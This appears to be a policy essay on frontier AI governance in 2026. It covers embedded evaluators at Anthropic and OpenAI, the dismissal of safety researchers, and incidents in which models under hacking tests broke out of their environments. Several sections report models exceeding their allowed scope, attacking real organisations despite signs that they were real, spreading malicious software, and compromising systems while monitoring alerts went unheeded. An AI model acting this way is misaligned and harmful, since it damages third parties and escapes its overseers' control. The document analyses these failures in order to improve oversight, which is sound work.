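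Differences in access help explain the two outcomes. The October reviewers had few secrets to reveal because they had seen only one document. Evaluators who see more can reach better conclusions, but they can share less of what persuaded them, so readers of the November study have to trust METR where they might otherwise have checked its reasoning. METR could at least say where redactions mattered, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to make such disclosures "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. This right protects readers from mistaking a partial account for a full one, though they still cannot see what was withheld.

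OpenAI's restrictions are tighter, and some affect the investigation itself. In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work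 exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The ban on publishing results about internal models may matter most. In late 2026, both companies worry most about AI that speeds up AI research, and that threat comes largely from models the public cannot use. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but only OpenAI will learn what it finds.

OpenAI also makes the final decision in a dispute. It approves each Transluce staff member and decides whether they may see more than the agreement provides. If they object to a refusal or a redaction, they can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. The committee also receives the full findings. This is a useful safeguard against a manager who wants to hide bad findings, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure, much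 as the Trust is part of Anthropic's.

Some of the terms favour the evaluators more than one might expect. Transluce takes no payment beyond its computing costs, equipment and workspace, and it will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo's agreement does not let OpenAI request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already set out the areas it wanted assessors to cover and the principles they should follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal when researchers find security flaws, but it is harder to justify when they find that a company has misjudged its own safety.

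### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it announced the pilot, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. At least one of the cases involved METR.

Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe what the researchers had done.

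Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In the letter, the three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in, and said they feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly.

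Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who passes secrets to an outside organisation, even a friendly one, and good legal reasons not to publish the details. But a company that wanted to punish an employee for candour would also have reason to keep the details private.

The effect on evaluation is much the same whoever is right. An employee who read both accounts could reasonably conclude that they might lose their job for helping an evaluator too freely, and that the company would decide afterwards what "too freely" meant. OpenAI's rule that only approved staff may speak to assessors at least makes the limits clearer in advance, but it also means that evaluators hear first from people OpenAI has chosen. A written rule protecting employees who answer an evaluator's questions in good faith would be more useful, especially if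 someone other than the company enforced it.

### Outside experts and public authority

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is too close to the people it evaluates, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

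The first objection starts from METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to withdraw. That standard is fair, and working in Anthropic's offices every day will not weaken the ties. Still, METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, which is some evidence that the ties have not made METR timid. The staffing problem is also real, but money and time could fix it.

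The third objection is decisive for the insider claim. A bank supervisor works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot send the supervisor away. METR, by contrast, is at Anthropic by invitation. It can embarrass the company, which gives it some leverage when Anthropic is about to go public, but it cannot forbid a release. The terms of OpenAI's pilot do not give assessors that power either.

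Suppose a developer went much further and let evaluators block a model. If the developer picked the evaluators, the insider claim would still hold, because the developer's chosen experts would be making the decision. If an independent scientific society picked them, the claim would be false, but the arrangement would be more technocratic than before, because a few unelected specialists would decide how much danger everyone else must live with.

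Expert review can therefore answer the charge that companies assess themselves, but not the charge of technocracy. Starr distinguishes estimating a risk from accepting it. METR and Anthropic agree that the risk from misalignment was low in July 2026, which makes the estimate more credible. But neither is entitled to decide for the public that a low risk of catastrophe is acceptable in return for better software.

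Democracies leave many technical decisions to experts, and one might object that voters cannot judge training runs. But legislators give those experts their task and can take it away. Transluce itself writes that assessments like its own cannot replace other forms of public accountability and oversight.

The estimates are also less settled than words like "audit" suggest. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing and verification is premature. Financial auditors check accounts against established rules, but no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Even good scores on alignment tests may only mean that a model has learned to game them. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop if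 everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

That argument is a problem for a system in which trusted evaluators see the evidence and everyone else sees their conclusions. It applies equally to a regulator, who would also need methods. If Anthropic published everything, details that help outsiders judge its progress could also help its rivals catch up. A regulator could receive those details in confidence, as the Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full findings. The evaluators could then do much the same work, but they would report to a regulator that the company had not chosen and that could tell it to stop.

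## Whether the frameworks cover the harms and failures that occur

A regulator with the power to stop a model would still need to know what to look for. Under the frameworks, evaluators look mainly for dangerous abilities in a model. The location claim is that this wrongly places safety in the model rather than in organisations and society. The dangers each company chose to list help to test this claim, as do the accidents of 2026, when models under test got into real outside systems.

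### The harms each framework counts

The twelve frameworks METR compared in December 2025 most often covered the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. The table shows how the three leading developers' lists had changed by the end of February 2026.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
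| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Removed February 2026 | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Removed February 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion or manipulation | No | Removed April 2025 | Added September 2025 |
| Sabotage or misalignment by the model itself | Added February 2026 | No | Yes |
| Discrimination, invasion of privacy, ordinary fraud | No | No | No |

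OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework covers, leaving it to its usage rules and misuse investigations. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Anthropic had left this kind of risk out, judging it too poorly understood. All three companies have access to much the same research, so the difference probably has more to do with what each thinks a framework is for than with the evidence.

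Anthropic's new policy drops cyberattacks without giving a reason. The change is smaller than it may appear because, as Williams and Freund point out, the old policy never made cyberattacks a formal category and only listed them as a capability under "active assessment". Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such attacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, that view is hard to reconcile with the law the company proposed to Congress in June, which covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A month later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into outside organisations.

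None of the three companies' frameworks covers discrimination, privacy or ordinary fraud. The frameworks of two other developers, Cohere and NVIDIA, do list unlawful discrimination.

The usual reply is that other policies and laws deal with these harms. A bank that rejects loan applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a person or a model made the decision, and a court that the developer did not choose can rule on the violation. The public therefore has more power over discrimination than over catastrophic risk, and adding discrimination to a framework might achieve little.

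The reply works less well for harms that are small for each victim but very large in total. If a model helped criminals take $2,000 from each of 100 million people, the damage would be $200 billion, which is on the scale that Anthropic and OpenAI called catastrophic in 2023. Prosecutors could pursue the criminals under fraud law afterwards, but none of the three frameworks has a threshold for fraud that would make a developer hold back the model.

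### How system safety explains accidents

Even with fraud added to the list, the framework would still assess danger by what a model can do. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, objected to this approach in his 2025 response to the International AI Safety Report. He draws on system safety, which engineers developed for aircraft, chemical plants and other complex systems that often run on software.

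Because an accident can happen even when every component works as designed, engineers in this tradition study how people and machines control one another. An operator controls a machine, managers control the operator, and a regulator controls the managers. To keep the system safe, each of them needs a rule to enforce, an accurate picture of what they are controlling, the power to act, and feedback on whether their actions worked. After an accident, investigators look for where one of these was missing.

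Suppose a plant operator opens a valve at the wrong moment because a gauge is stuck. Investigators with a narrow focus would blame the gauge or the operator. In a system safety investigation, they would also find out who knew the gauge was stuck, why managers had put off the repair, and whether the operator could have shut down the plant without asking permission.

Dobbe credits the International AI Safety Report with recognising that AI needs this kind of approach, but he objects that people add organisational factors to a technical analysis when they should include them from the beginning. The same objection can be made against a capability threshold, because it is a rule about one component, and the rest of the framework depends on whether that component has crossed it.

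### What failed in Anthropic's tests and the British one

The four incidents that Anthropic disclosed all happened in tests of hacking ability built by one outside firm, Irregular. Claude had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have access and neither company knew.

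Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the checks that could have caught the mistake. Before the tests began, nobody carefully verified that the environment was sealed. Nobody monitored the tests live either, although Anthropic later reported that each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits. In one scenario, Irregular had given the fictional target the same name as a real company.

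When Anthropic tried to notify the three affected organisations it then knew about, the two it could reach had not noticed anything. In one incident, Claude also released malicious software to the public, and 15 outside systems ran it. The earliest incident dates from January 2026, but Anthropic began looking for such incidents only in July, after OpenAI disclosed a break-in of its own.

In April, Anthropic had already started a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Staff had apparently thought of the tests as a way to find danger and paid less attention to the danger of running them.

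The incident at the UK AI Security Institute had a different cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as was its standard practice for such tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute has since changed the practice. The incident suggests that public authority is not enough, because a government body designed the test and made the error.

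### What failed at OpenAI

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face also began with a hacking test. It involved GPT-5.6 Sol and, above all, a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated". OpenAI later published a technical report, whose timeline shows how many chances staff had to intervene:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw a model using the internet when it was not supposed to.
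- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, and those on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- **5 July:** After an outage, staff found that models had compromised an internal service. They took it offline and added protections. The leaders responsible for incidents did not realise that models had been exchanging messages, or what this meant.
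- **7 July:** The hacking tests resumed.
- **11–13 July:** Models broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, which its own security team had detected and stopped.
- **19–20 July:** OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network, connected it to the break-in and told Hugging Face.

A monitoring tool correctly raised an alert in June, so the problem was not simply a lack of technology. The people who received the alert underestimated what the models could do, and apparently had no rule requiring them to stop the test. Their leaders were never fully informed. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

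Two OpenAI employees had e-mailed top executives months earlier to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of New York Times reporting. The executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models would come out on time.

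### How much of the fault was the model's

But the organisations were not solely to blame. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because Claude had seemed to believe that everything it attacked was simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, after replaying the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model generally attacked anyway and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had read the evidence in a biased way and pursued its task recklessly.

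Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The comparison suggests that a better-trained model would have done less damage after the same human mistake. The percentages themselves mean little, because the test tries to provoke bad behaviour and a model may correctly believe that it is in a simulation.

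The problems in the training had organisational causes. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task within the rules. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. It also says that by the spring it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and that reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms.

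Mythos 5 was therefore more reckless partly because of ordinary decisions about usability and speed. System safety can easily account for such decisions because it treats the model as one part of the system and its training as another part, which people can control well or badly. A framework that tests only the finished model would miss them. In this case, Anthropic's pre-release tests also did not reveal misalignment this severe.

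### Whether a threshold would have prevented the incidents

No capability threshold applied to the Anthropic incidents, because the company's policy had never had one for cyberattacks. Three of the four incidents happened after the policy had stopped covering cyberattacks. A threshold might not have helped. Claude used only basic techniques, so these models could have fallen below a threshold high enough to single out catastrophic hacking ability. The same open connection would have been risky with a weaker model, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had already misused it in January.

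OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had thresholds for hacking, but it requires safeguards against a model's dangers during development only at the Critical level. At the High level, it calls for safeguards before release and appropriate security controls during development. Those controls might have covered the test environment, depending on what OpenAI considered appropriate. The release rule could not have helped with a prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release.

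OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in Europe and California, also mainly covers released models. It includes internal models only when the danger comes from a model getting around oversight, as arguably happened in the Hugging Face incident.

If OpenAI had classed the prototype as Critical beforehand, the required safeguards might well have prevented the break-in. But OpenAI tests whether a model has Critical hacking ability by letting it try to hack, with the usual safeguards switched off so that they don't hide what it can do. For the Critical safeguards to apply during that test, the developer has to assume before it starts that the model is Critical, as OpenAI did in August when it could not rule out that Astra was.

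At the British institute, a threshold would have made a difference only if it had also applied to outside testers. Anthropic's filters for released models might have stopped the attacks, and the company found that they would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But it had turned them off in those cases, for the same reason as OpenAI. Under the frameworks, developers are thus expected to run their most dangerous models with the least protection, and until 2026 the frameworks included little guidance on how to do so safely.

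A defender can fairly answer that the frameworks address catastrophes and never promised to prevent break-ins on this scale. Nobody died, and the incidents were far from catastrophic. But a developer would rely on much the same staff, contractors and alerts to contain a model that could cause a catastrophe. If nobody stopped a hacking test after an alert about it in June 2026, that is evidence about how the company might respond to a more serious alert.

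### What the developers changed

In its first response, Anthropic built software that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment, ends the test and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to accept new rules. The rules require testers to verify that the test environment is isolated before each evaluation, check that the task can be solved, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor it live. They are a better answer to the original failure than the software, because that failure was a misunderstanding between two companies. METR agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks, and Anthropic's employees have permission to share confidential information with it.

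OpenAI's technical report divides its plan into security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. Only incident response is mainly about the organisation. The report concentrates on technical lessons, while OpenAI separately reviews how it responds to alignment incidents. This separation is close to what Dobbe complains of, since the decision to let the test continue was one of the main causes of the accident and should be analysed together with the software flaws.

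A month later, OpenAI went further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to write structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety cases normally concern whether a system is safe to deploy, but OpenAI wants them while the model is still being trained. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor.

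The guidelines have three parts, on technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the details. The technical part covers alignment training, isolation and monitoring. The operational part would change who can object and who can stop a run:

- Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to reply.
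- Senior leaders for research and safety, along with the chief scientist, review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
- The leader in charge of a run answers for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and safety counts in performance reviews.
- A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
- If a new problem undermines the safety case, a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

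Under its guidelines, OpenAI would also publish its findings after serious incidents and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible. It was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

Some of these rules fit the summer's failures better than others. A dissenting report would have made the two employees' warnings part of the process and required someone to answer them. The automatic pause would probably have made no difference in June, because staff acknowledged the alert and then let the test continue. The plan for new problems fits the events of 5 July much better, when staff found a compromised service and then resumed testing two days later. But the break-in happened during tests, and the guidelines are about training, so OpenAI would have to apply the same rule to both.

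The guidelines therefore go beyond technical safeguards by giving named people the power to stop a run and make others listen to objections, which is the kind of control system safety engineers look for. The weaker form of the location claim, that the safeguards are all in the model, is no longer a fair criticism of what OpenAI says it will do. The stronger form, about which causes of harm a company looks for, still applies. A safety case for a training run is about whether the model might misbehave or escape, so there is no reason for it to cover fraud, manipulation or how well a company like Hugging Face could defend itself.

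It is also uncertain whether OpenAI's culture will support its safety procedures. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises an essay by David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for a dozen OpenAI launches. He blames the culture rather than a missing rule, because people who hurry from launch to launch have little time to be careful. The company answers that it is still improving how it handles safety and security.

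Eleven days after publishing the guidelines, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe the freedom to raise concerns and work with outside experts without fear as "itself an essential safety mechanism". A dissenting report, for example, is useful only if its writer is willing to include the worst problems.

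Production pressure is the hardest cause to remove. The executives who reportedly dismissed the warnings were worried about a release date, and the guidelines don't cover how OpenAI should set one. Under the guidelines, any senior reviewer can stop a run that isn't safe enough, whatever the schedule. But reviewers would have to use this veto against colleagues who are waiting for the model, probably before anything has visibly gone wrong.
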